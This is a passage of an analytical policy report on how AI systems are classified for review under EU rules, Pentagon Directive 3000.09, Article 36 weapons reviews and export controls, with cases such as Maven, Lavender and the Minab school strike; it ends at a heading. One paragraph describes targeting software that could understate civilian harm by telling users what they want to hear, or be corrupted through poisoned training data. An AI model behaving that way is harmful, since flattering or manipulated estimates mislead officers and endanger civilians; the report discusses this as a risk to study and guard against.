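A grid operator might use AI to forecast the next evening's demand for electricity, then decide from the forecast which power stations to run. If the forecast is far too low on a freezing night, the operator may run short of reserves and have to cut off some customers. Under the draft, this forecasting is not high-risk because other systems handle the core safety functions. The Commission also finds that software that forecasts imbalances on the grid every 15 minutes is not high-risk. It accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability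 and disrupt supply, but finds no direct link between the software and the harm.

This is defensible. Demand forecasts are never exact, so operators keep reserves, and protective equipment can disconnect a failing line regardless of the forecast. The draft tells providers to take such backups into account. If these backups work, a bad forecast costs money but does not endanger anyone.

The argument is weaker where the draft relies on the operator, as with a tool that warns a control room of a coming outage. The Commission considers this tool not high-risk partly because it "only enriches the decision-making options" of the staff, even though it states in the same draft that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. The Commission adds that a false warning would not cause an outage, but this does not address a missed warning, after which the staff might do nothing because the software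 had reported no problem.

The draft also classifies software that looks for anomalies in grid data differently depending on how it is described. The software is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as distributing load or shutting down, but not if it flags anomalies for a person to check. A control-room tool could easily fit both descriptions.

In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision because lenders nearly always followed it. A comparable test for the grid would be how often the operator departs from the forecast. If the operator almost never does, the forecast is in effect the decision about which power stations run.

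The final guidelines may have to give more weight to consequences, because the draft appeared two months before the European Parliament and Council amended the rules on safety components. Under the amended Act, a failure can count as dangerous without a direct link between the software and the harm. The forecasting software's category would then depend on whether the reserves and protective equipment could cope with a bad forecast. An operator could test this before buying the software by simulating past cold nights with forecasts that were deliberately too low.

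## Which military AI systems does the Pentagon review as weapons?

The Pentagon reviews a missile that can choose its own targets much more strictly than software that recommends targets to an officer. This distinction comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version dates from January 2023. The directive binds the armed forces, but the department can rewrite it because it is not a law.

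The Pentagon's strictest requirement for autonomous weapons is senior review. Three top officials must approve a weapon before the armed forces formally develop it, and three must approve it again before the forces use it. A system needs this review only if it is a weapon system, it is autonomous, and no exemption or waiver applies.

### Is it a weapon system?

The U.S. Department of Defense applies the directive to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (such as laser- or wire-guided ones), mines, unexploded ordnance, and any system that is not a weapon system.

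The directive doesn't cover a surveillance drone that navigates and picks out vehicles by itself, because the drone is unarmed. If the army puts a missile on the same drone, the directive applies. Cyber programs are exempt even when they are used as weapons. A program that chose enemy computers and disabled them by itself would need no senior review under the directive, even if one of those computers ran a power station.

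The exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems matters most for AI software. The directive does not define "weapon system" but refers readers to the department's general dictionary of military terms. The directive also does not specify how closely software must be tied to a missile or gun to count as part of the weapon.

### Is it autonomous?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it.

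A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. An officer who sends a munition against six tanks crossing a certain bridge is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer instead sends the munition to attack any tank of the same model in the valley, the munition selects the target and is autonomous.

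A semi-autonomous weapon may, by itself, find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target. The operator only has to control which target is selected.

It is not always clear whether the software or an officer selects the target. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or specific group "for engagement", and software that puts a vehicle at the top of a strike list has arguably done that. But if an officer has to accept the suggestion before a weapon fires, the officer formally controls the decision. The directive requires training and a display that operators can understand, but it does not set a minimum time for considering a target or require the officer to check the target against another source.

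### Does an exemption apply?

Four kinds of weapon system do not need senior review. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the directive.

| Exempt system | Example |
|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | A missile that homes in on a vehicle an operator has chosen |
| An autonomous weapon that an operator supervises, defending a base with people in it or a crewed vehicle or vessel against sudden or massed attacks on it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
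| An autonomous weapon that an operator supervises, defending a deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle or vessel | The same gun on an uncrewed ship |
| An autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force | A jammer that disrupts enemy radars |

All the exempt weapons except the semi-autonomous ones may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. The case for exempting defensive weapons is that a crew facing twenty incoming missiles has no time to approve each shot. But these weapons can still kill the wrong people, because a materiel target such as an aircraft may have a crew inside. Automated tracking in the Patriot, a defensive system of this general kind, contributed to three deaths in 2003.

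Weapons that are exempt from review by the department's top officials, such as semi-autonomous missiles, must still meet the rest of the directive. The armed forces must test the weapons' hardware and software under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to deceive them, and must carry out a legal review.

The exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, much as the EU's high-risk category depends on the provider's intended purpose. The service developing the weapon normally makes the initial judgement about whether it is exempt. It can ask a working group of officials from across the department for advice, but the directive does not require this. Department guidance must tell the service to document why a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and again before use. The directive does not require anyone to publish that record.

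### Approval and waivers

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development begins. They check, among other things, that it is designed to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask the operator for more input. They also check its testing plans and a preliminary legal review.

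Officials review the weapon again before it goes into operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. This time they look at test results, training and a completed legal review. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Exercises and experiments do not count as operational use, but a prototype that troops use in real operations needs approval.

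A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if it differs so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The differences can be in its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or in the countermeasures expected from an enemy. The rule is sensible for software that changes often, but somebody has to decide when many small updates add up to a substantial difference.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review at the request of one of the officials who conduct it. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers. This requirement does not cover weapons that a service has wrongly classified as exempt, because exempt weapons need no waiver.

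### No requirement for a human in the loop

The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgement before launch, so American policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although people often believe it does. For example, a commander might send a munition to attack any air-defence radar it finds within a ten-kilometre area during the next half hour. Nobody would approve the particular radar it hits, but the commander would have chosen the type of target, the place and the time. Senior officials would have to review this munition, and they could approve it.

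The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It has a procedure for approving weapons that work without a person, and most of that procedure would be pointless if a person had to approve every attack.

The mistaken belief can also make a system with a human in the loop seem more carefully reviewed than it is. A weapon is usually exempt from senior review if a person selects each target, because it then counts as semi-autonomous.

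### From the camera to the munition

Suppose an unarmed drone films a road. Software combines the drone's video with satellite images and intercepted radio messages, identifies possible targets and ranks them. An officer approves a strike on the top-ranked vehicle, and a guided munition hits it.

| Link | How the directive treats it | Testing under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
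| Drone and camera | Unarmed platform | No | No |
| Software that ranks targets | Outside, if it is separate from a weapon system | No | No |
| Officer | The operator who selects the target | Not a system, though operators of covered weapons need training | No |
| Guided munition | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Yes | No |

The directive requires testing and legal review only for the munition, and no part of the chain gets senior review. The directive wouldn't cover the munition either if an operator had to guide it manually with a laser.

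The software's category is less certain than it appears in the table. The directive's list of things a semi-autonomous weapon may do includes both pointing out possible targets and ranking selected ones. If the manufacturer builds the ranking software into an armed drone, the software becomes part of a weapon system and must be tested as such. But the same software can count as an ordinary information system if an intelligence unit runs it on a separate server.

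The munition's tests may not reveal the software's mistakes. Suppose the software lists 100 targets, ten of them wrongly, and the officer catches four of the errors. A munition that always hits its aim point will destroy the other six. All six would count as successes in a test that measured only the munition's accuracy.

Concentrating on the munition makes some sense, because nobody can undo an explosion, while an officer can still reject an entry on a target list. Human analysts also draw up faulty lists, and the under secretaries don't review each analyst. But a fault in shared software can affect every unit that uses it, whereas an analyst's errors stay within that analyst's work.

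If the unit removes the officer and lets the software send targets straight to the munition, the software and munition together can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They then fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system and need senior review unless an exemption applies. The unit might be able to make this change just by altering a software permission.

### The Maven Smart System

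Maven, the Pentagon's best-known targeting software, resembles the second link in this chain. It began in 2017 as a flagship AI project and automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which is built for intelligence and targeting.

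In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record, meaning a formal acquisition programme. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says this effectively made Maven the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and forces across the services.

A programme of record is an administrative category and does not make Maven a weapon system. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They add that the US has used such software in operations, most recently in Iran. Maven reportedly includes Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic.

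Reviewing Maven alone would leave out similar software. The Navy and the Air Force have their own programmes to connect sensors and weapons, and the Army is developing another even though it has a Maven contract. Drone manufacturers also supply software to control their drones. A rule that named Maven would soon fail to cover software that a service used instead.

Maven may still be tested even though it falls outside the directive. The Pentagon's guidance on "responsible AI" applies to AI in general, whether or not it is part of a weapon system. The GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, which included tools for identifying targets and for tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidance, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't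 always followed, report shows* (2026).

Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026, and some were at an early stage. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidance. The guidance's limited legal weight is a more lasting problem. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that it is a memo and "not a department instruction". The directive, by contrast, requires the armed forces to make AI in weapons consistent with the department's strategy for responsible AI. As of February, the office that helps with education on the guidance had filled three of its ten authorised positions.

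### How often has senior review happened?

According to an official statement in 2019, no weapon had needed senior review in the roughly seven years since the directive was issued.

That could mean the armed forces had not yet developed an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions. It could also mean that they designed weapons to fit an exemption and avoid the review, for instance by requiring an operator's approval. That requirement might have made the weapons safer, or the operator might have approved whatever appeared on the screen. A service might also have misclassified a weapon. The statement alone does not show which explanation is right, so it does not prove that the review is useless or that it held up useful weapons.

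Little has become public since. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in September 2023 that the department was always evaluating which reviews potential systems needed, but could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive.

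Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could learn a lot from the list of conditions under which a weapon passed its tests. A yearly count of reviews, exemptions and waivers would reveal much less, and it would show whether weapons regularly go through senior review or almost none do.

### A rule based on the number of users

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act can apply to software that is not a weapon. It provides for a team from across the department to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The rule covers systems with at least 500 users and excludes those used only for research.

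Maven almost certainly meets this threshold, because several services use it. The rule could therefore lead to an assessment of the ranking software in the earlier example, even if nobody considers it part of a weapon. But an assessment, unlike senior review, does not require the under secretaries to approve the software before an officer relies on it.

The number of users is a reasonable measure of how far a fault could spread, and the department can count users without arguing about who made a decision. But it is a poor measure of how much harm each user could do. The rule would cover an office assistant that helps 600 people write emails but not a program that helps 40 officers choose targets, even if they used it for every air strike in a war. The research exclusion avoids burdening experiments, but it makes coverage depend on when an experiment becomes operational, and commanders in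 a war may want to use a promising prototype at once.

The assessment framework was still unfinished when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote their memo. They want the Pentagon, without waiting for the framework, to fund more testing of AI that contributes to decisions on the use of force.

### Should the directive cover targeting software?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to review software that suggests strike options as a weapon, because they think it can shape an attack before a person considers the attack. They describe an officer who asks for options against a target that is about to move. The software limits the options to aircraft already nearby and suggests a munition with a larger blast radius. It updates its estimate of civilian harm, and the officer, the commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. All three use their judgement,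 but they depend on the software to estimate the harm and select the options they see.

The estimate could be wrong because an enemy has fed the software false sensor data or tampered with its training. The software might also play down civilian harm because it has learned to tell users what they want to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that such failures have been observed in experiments with advanced models. They describe the failures as plausible risks in military use but do not claim that any have been seen in a fielded targeting system.

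The proposal calls for an updated directive that would make a specific person accountable for each engagement involving targeting software. The directive would also require logs and readable records of the model's reasoning, as well as a legal review of the software. The proposal also calls for operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. It would not send every targeting program to senior review.

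Careful review could require a lot of staff. If software produced 1,000 targets a day and each took ten minutes to check, a unit would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts for a single stage of review. Commanders who bought the software for its speed would object. But if nobody has ten minutes to check a target, the officer's approval is weak evidence that the target is right.

In the CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande also want the directive to cover software, but mainly so that the United States can build and use it faster and more coherently. They argue that software connecting drones, sensors and weapons will decide future wars. In Ukraine, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, and a strike with one small drone can require three to six people. Bondar and Mande think only software can manage fighting on that scale. They want the government to own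 the connecting software, train troops with it from the start and evaluate how it performs.

CSIS proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or is software that commands one. The current definition is already based on what a system can do, but CSIS says people still apply it to the drone or missile rather than to the software. The new wording would make clear that software counts too.

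The proposed definition would not necessarily cover Maven, because the software still needs human intervention if an officer must approve each target. The paper also says that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which is much broader and could include a program that only ranks targets. The department would have to choose between these versions. The IAPS proposal avoids this problem because it applies to recommendations as well as autonomous action.

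Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a smaller change, updating the existing definitions, because people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An update could, for example, specify whether software "selects" a target when it puts the target on a list, or only when it can send a weapon there. That would make classification more predictable, but if only the officer counted as selecting the target, targeting software would be more firmly outside the directive than it is now.

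### The Pentagon's case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risks of developing military AI too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as quoted by NPR. He called staffing and committee cycles of months or years unacceptable. There is a serious argument for this view, because if an enemy can update its drones every week, a force that spends a year approving each change may lose soldiers whom a less thoroughly reviewed weapon would have saved.

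This argument is stronger for some reviews than for others. Requiring three officials to approve every software update would be slow. Logging the targets that software recommends and officers reject takes little time and could help engineers improve the software. Unreliable weapons can also slow an army down, because troops who have seen a system attack the wrong vehicle may stop using it.

The Pentagon has also tried to remove limits set by its suppliers. It ordered AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's limit on weapons also depended on a category. It covered fully autonomous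 weapons, so it did not stop Claude from reportedly becoming part of Maven, where a person formally makes the decision.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 version appears to be the latest publicly available, though the Pentagon may have issued an update without announcing it.

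The memorandum gives only general instructions for the update. The new text must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit a wider policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. That policy also calls for testing all AI that national-security agencies adopt, whether or not it is in a weapon. CSIS sees support for its broader definition in the memorandum's requirement that AI systems themselves be controllable. That reading is possible, but the memorandum does not order the Pentagon to treat targeting software as a weapon.

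Software that remains outside the directive could come under a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, which the White House ordered by the same date. This policy should be consistent with OMB's rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate," so its drafters could omit OMB's "principal basis" test. If they adopted the test, software that ranked targets could be high-impact whenever officers relied mainly on its ranking.

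The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's national-security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) calls this a sweeping revision of earlier guardrails. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, is now responsible for the use of AI. Michael Horowitz, who also co-wrote the study of the aircraft experiments described earlier, used to direct the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review.

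In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked whether the 90-day deadline allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. He also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, grouping autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations in one question although the 2023 directive treats them differently. He warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident so that an allied country would restrict American use of its bases or airspace.

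The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November requires the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The article also reports deadlines for the choice of a commander, career fields for robotics and talks with Congress about the command's buying powers, but none for an update to Directive 3000.09.

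## Must targeting software be reviewed under the law of war?

Targeting software that falls outside the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 may still need a legal review, because international law has a broader rule. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A country that studies, develops, buys or adopts one must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The country must not use it if every use would be illegal, but if only some uses would be, the reviewer sets conditions on its use. For example, a reviewer might allow an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack empty vehicles but not people.

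The treaty does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", so lawyers disagree about whether the words cover software that only advises a commander.

### Who has to carry out reviews

More than 170 countries have joined Additional Protocol I, but researchers know of fewer than 20 that review new weapons, as Buchan notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026). Countries usually keep their reviews secret, so the real number may be higher. Article 36 of the protocol doesn't specify who conducts the review. It could be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser.

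The United States and Israel have both used targeting software extensively. Neither has joined the protocol, but both review new weapons. The United States does so as policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law, meaning a rule that binds even countries outside the treaty because states generally follow it as a legal duty. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) say it arguably is. Few reviews are known, which weakens their position because custom depends on what states do.

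Buchan finds a narrower duty in the Geneva Conventions themselves, which both countries have joined and which require them to "ensure respect" for the law of war. In Buchan's view, a country can't do that if it sends equipment into battle without checking that troops can use it lawfully. This duty requires a check only before fielding, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study.

American policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute article by two US Army officers, explains that the reviewing lawyer asks whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. The lawyer may then recommend training or limits on its use. These questions suit bullets and gas better than software. A program that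 ranks targets does not injure anyone directly and belongs to no prohibited category, so the lawyer would learn much only from the question about indiscriminate effects.

In the United States, a lawyer might never review targeting software. According to Buchan, the country reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods of warfare more generally. In 1979 the US Army limited the term "weapon system" to components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect", which would include a shell but not the software that suggested where to fire it. However, a Pentagon purchasing directive requires information systems to comply with the law of armed conflict, so military lawyers may still examine targeting software.

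### Does advice count as a means of warfare?

The case for leaving advisory software out of review starts from the claim that it is not a weapon. A weapon is something a force can use to carry out attacks, and the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence. Software that puts a building at the top of a list doesn't injure anyone or damage anything.

A common definition of "means" covers equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. On a narrow reading of this definition, the software's impact is only indirect, because an officer has to read a recommendation, judge it and order a strike before anything happens.

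That leaves "method", a way of using weapons, such as bombing from high altitude. The commander chooses the method, and the software only makes suggestions. If every step of this argument is correct, Article 36 doesn't apply, and civilians depend for protection on the commander's separate duties to attack only military targets and to avoid excessive harm.

Buchan rejects the claim that targeting software is not a means of warfare. Under the test Buchan adopts, a surveillance system is a means of warfare if it collects and processes information that a force uses in targeting. Software that helps staff find enemy fighters or buildings does this, so Buchan would have it reviewed even though a person makes the final decision.

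Buchan has the better argument. A new rifle also does nothing until a soldier decides to fire it, but armies must still review rifles. A human decision between the equipment and the harm therefore can't be enough to rule out a review. The more serious worry is that the category could become too broad. Fuel trucks, weather forecasts and spreadsheets all help a force to attack, and lawyers could not usefully review every one. But this is a reason to ask how closely a system is tied to an attack, not to exempt all software that gives advice.

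The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reaches a similar result, mainly through the word "method". It told the United Nations in 2025 that the duty to review covers AI built into weapons, which it calls a means, and AI that influences how forces use weapons, which it calls a method. Buchan reserves "method" for the general way a force uses a weapon and excludes particular tactics, so the term fits software that changes the pace of a whole bombing campaign better than it fits a planning aid that one unit occasionally consults.

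### A map, a target list and a chatbot

The strictest test is whether software is an "integral element" of a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a review of a missile must include a targeting sensor if the force buys and installs it as part of the missile system. Buchan applies this test to Israel's Iron Dome, which detects incoming rockets, predicts where they will land, decides which to intercept and guides the interceptors. Buchan considers the whole system a weapon because these steps form one continuous process.

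The table shows how the tests apply to three kinds of tool. Buchan addresses maps and targeting software directly, and the other answers follow from the definitions.

| Tool | Integral to a weapon? | Processes information for targeting? | Influences how forces use weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A map of terrain for navigation | No | No | Very little |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Usually not, if it runs separately from the weapon | Yes | Yes |
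| A general chatbot bought for office work | No | Not in its expected use | Not in its expected use |

Whether the ranking tool is reviewed depends on which test a country uses. Under Article 36, the tool needs a review as a means of warfare, but a country that reviews only weapon systems could leave it out.

Reviewers consider a system's normal or expected use and ignore possible misuse. A headquarters that buys a chatbot for writing emails therefore doesn't need to review it just because an officer might someday ask it which radar to bomb first. If officers routinely ask it such questions, targeting has become part of its expected use. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep". Their example is Maven, which analysed video until operators experimented with it and began using it for targeting. Intention creep can happen without a new purchase or even an update, so the lawyers may not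 hear about it.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military used two systems to suggest targets in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Gospel identifies buildings and other structures, and Lavender identifies people it links to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Buchan, analysts check the suggestions and more senior intelligence officers make the final choice.

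In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army had approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system right about 90% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

If Lavender was wrong about 10% of people, checking that each person is male would catch few of the mistakes, because a man wrongly linked to Hamas would pass. However, that error rate comes from the officers' account and depends on how the people checking the sample decided who belonged to an armed group.

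The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said its systems are information tools for analysts, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

Even if this reply is accurate, Lavender still falls within Buchan's category, because a database that analysts search for people to attack processes information for targeting. The reply matters more to whether the individual strikes were lawful, since that can depend on whether an analyst checked each target carefully or for only 20 seconds.

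Assaad and Dorsey are highly critical of how Israel used Lavender and Gospel, yet they write that both systems "could, in principle," pass an Article 36 review. They mainly blame how many targets the systems produced, how quickly they produced them, and how the military handled those targets. A review of the software alone could therefore have approved both systems.

A review would have produced more findings about a companion system called Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes so that the military can strike them there. Its purpose alone shows that families and neighbours are at risk. In Buchan's view, the reviewer should warn commanders of this risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. Commanders would also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians were nearby or using a smaller munition.

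### Targeting in Iran

The United States used Maven on a large scale in its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications. It helped identify priority targets and suggested which unit should strike them and with what munition. It could also read damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes.

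*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said a human always makes the final decision about what to strike and when (quoted in *AI at war in Iran*, Harding, 2026).

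A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Officers may have taken longer than that to approve each target, because many can work at once and they may have prepared targets before the war. But Defense One (2026) concluded that Maven lets the process move faster than people can validate its steps.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did within Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Air Force Times reported that it ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Under Buchan's test, software that ranks or suggests targets is a means of warfare. Software that finds points of interest probably is too, if planners choose targets from among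 them. If Claude did draft the legal justifications, a reviewer should have examined that function especially carefully, because an officer would have received both the target and the reasons for approving it from the same system.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some counts are higher. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so much of the public account comes from unnamed sources.

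The school building was once part of a neighbouring military base. It was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, but American records still listed the site as military. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then recommended it as a target and that some staff trusted the system's recommendations too much. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials ignored the targeting platform's repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency". The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators had also found a missed note from an analyst and databases that did not share information.

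Early reports blamed people. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) took the same view. Bloomberg's later account is compatible with this explanation of where the error began. People failed to update a record, and Maven seems to have passed it on. But an officer may be less likely to question a ten-year-old record when it arrives as a new recommendation.

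Minab also weakens the case for leaving maps out of a review. A map that labels buildings as military is targeting information, unlike a map of hills and roads, which is only remotely connected to an attack. If software takes targets from such a labeled map, its review should cover the map's accuracy and age.

### What a review could find

A legal review of Maven could not have established that a particular building in Minab was a school, because reviewers assess the system in general, before an attack. The expected harm to civilians depends on who is at the target at the time of the attack.

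A reviewer could, however, have asked how Maven handled ten-year-old intelligence and required an analyst to confirm any such record before an officer approved the target. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings existed but officials could ignore them. A reviewer might have discovered this by watching staff use the software under time pressure. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm and so don't get them. A review before purchase would be a good time for militaries to request these features.

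Tests give the reviewer only part of the evidence needed. A system may distinguish soldiers from civilians well in trials, for reasons its developers can't explain, and then fail in a city unlike those in its training data. An enemy can also disguise civilian objects as military ones. If the developers can't satisfy the reviewer on these points, the reviewer can restrict the system to predictable surroundings, require direct human control or refuse approval. The review also depends on the tests having been done. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the battlefield has become "a testing ground" because forces are adopting military AI faster than they can test it.

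### Updates and commercial models

Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. A cyber-defence program would need one if its developers modified it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but making a drone lighter would not require one. Similarly, under US Army policy, troops who substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidate the earlier legal opinion. Assaad and Dorsey think a single review before deployment is no longer enough for models that keep changing, and suggest that continuous or repeated reviews may be necessary.

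An article by officers for the Lieber Institute describes an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks to stop targeting software from recognising them. Engineers might retrain the software within hours, but the Army's central legal office could not review every such change that fast. The article suggests that the office could review the basic system while lawyers closer to the fighting review the modifications. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field would always have the necessary technical knowledge. A rule based on a system's function could also miss the effects of retraining, because the software still looks for tanks but may now mistake a lorry carrying tyres for one. Repeating a fixed set of tests after each update would reveal some of these new errors, and the results could determine whether a lawyer has to review the software again.

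A commercial model is harder to review because the developer holds much of the information the reviewer needs. A country that buys a system must conduct its own review and can't rely on the seller's assurances. But its lawyers may need the company to explain the training data and test results to understand how the model might fail. The company may also change the model for all its customers, for reasons unrelated to war.

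The buyer may even replace the model. By May 2026, the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from supplying the military and recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over its role, according to Klare. A different model can make different mistakes, which tests of Claude would not reveal. But if Maven still performs the same tasks, a reviewer who looks only at its function could conclude that nothing material has changed.

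## How do export controls sort chips, software and AI models?

Governments control exports because of who might receive a product and what they could do with it, so export reviews seldom test whether an AI system works safely. An American company can send an unreliable chatbot to most countries without a licence, but it needs one to send China a chip above a certain speed, however reliable the chip is.

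An item's export classification, the control-list entry that matches it, triggers this review. Exporters normally classify their own items, although they can ask the government for a ruling. Some entries are based on what an item is or how well it performs, and others on what it was designed or marketed to do.

### Arms, dual-use goods and everything else

The United States keeps two main export control lists. The State Department runs the Munitions List, which covers arms and military equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the Commerce Control List, which mostly covers dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). Exporters check the Munitions List first because its licence requirements apply to almost every country. An item on neither list usually needs no licence, unless it is going to an embargoed country or a sanctioned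 buyer, or is for a prohibited use such as a missile programme.

The Munitions List includes fire-control systems and some command systems that link weapons. Targeting software could therefore need an arms-export licence even if it doesn't count as part of a weapon under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

Many entries on both lists cover items "specially designed" for a controlled product or function. Under the Commerce Department's definition, an item can qualify if its development gave it the properties that let it reach the controlled performance level. A part, accessory or piece of software can also qualify if it is for use with a controlled product. Several exceptions exclude ordinary parts, such as screws, and parts that do the same job in an uncontrolled product already in production.

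Two identical circuit boards can be classified differently depending on what their engineers intended. Suppose a company develops an image-processing board for a controlled drone. The board is probably "specially designed", even if it would work equally well in a drone that sprays crops. But if the company's records from the time show that its engineers were developing the board for both drones, an exception releases it from that definition.

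### How BIS measures a chip

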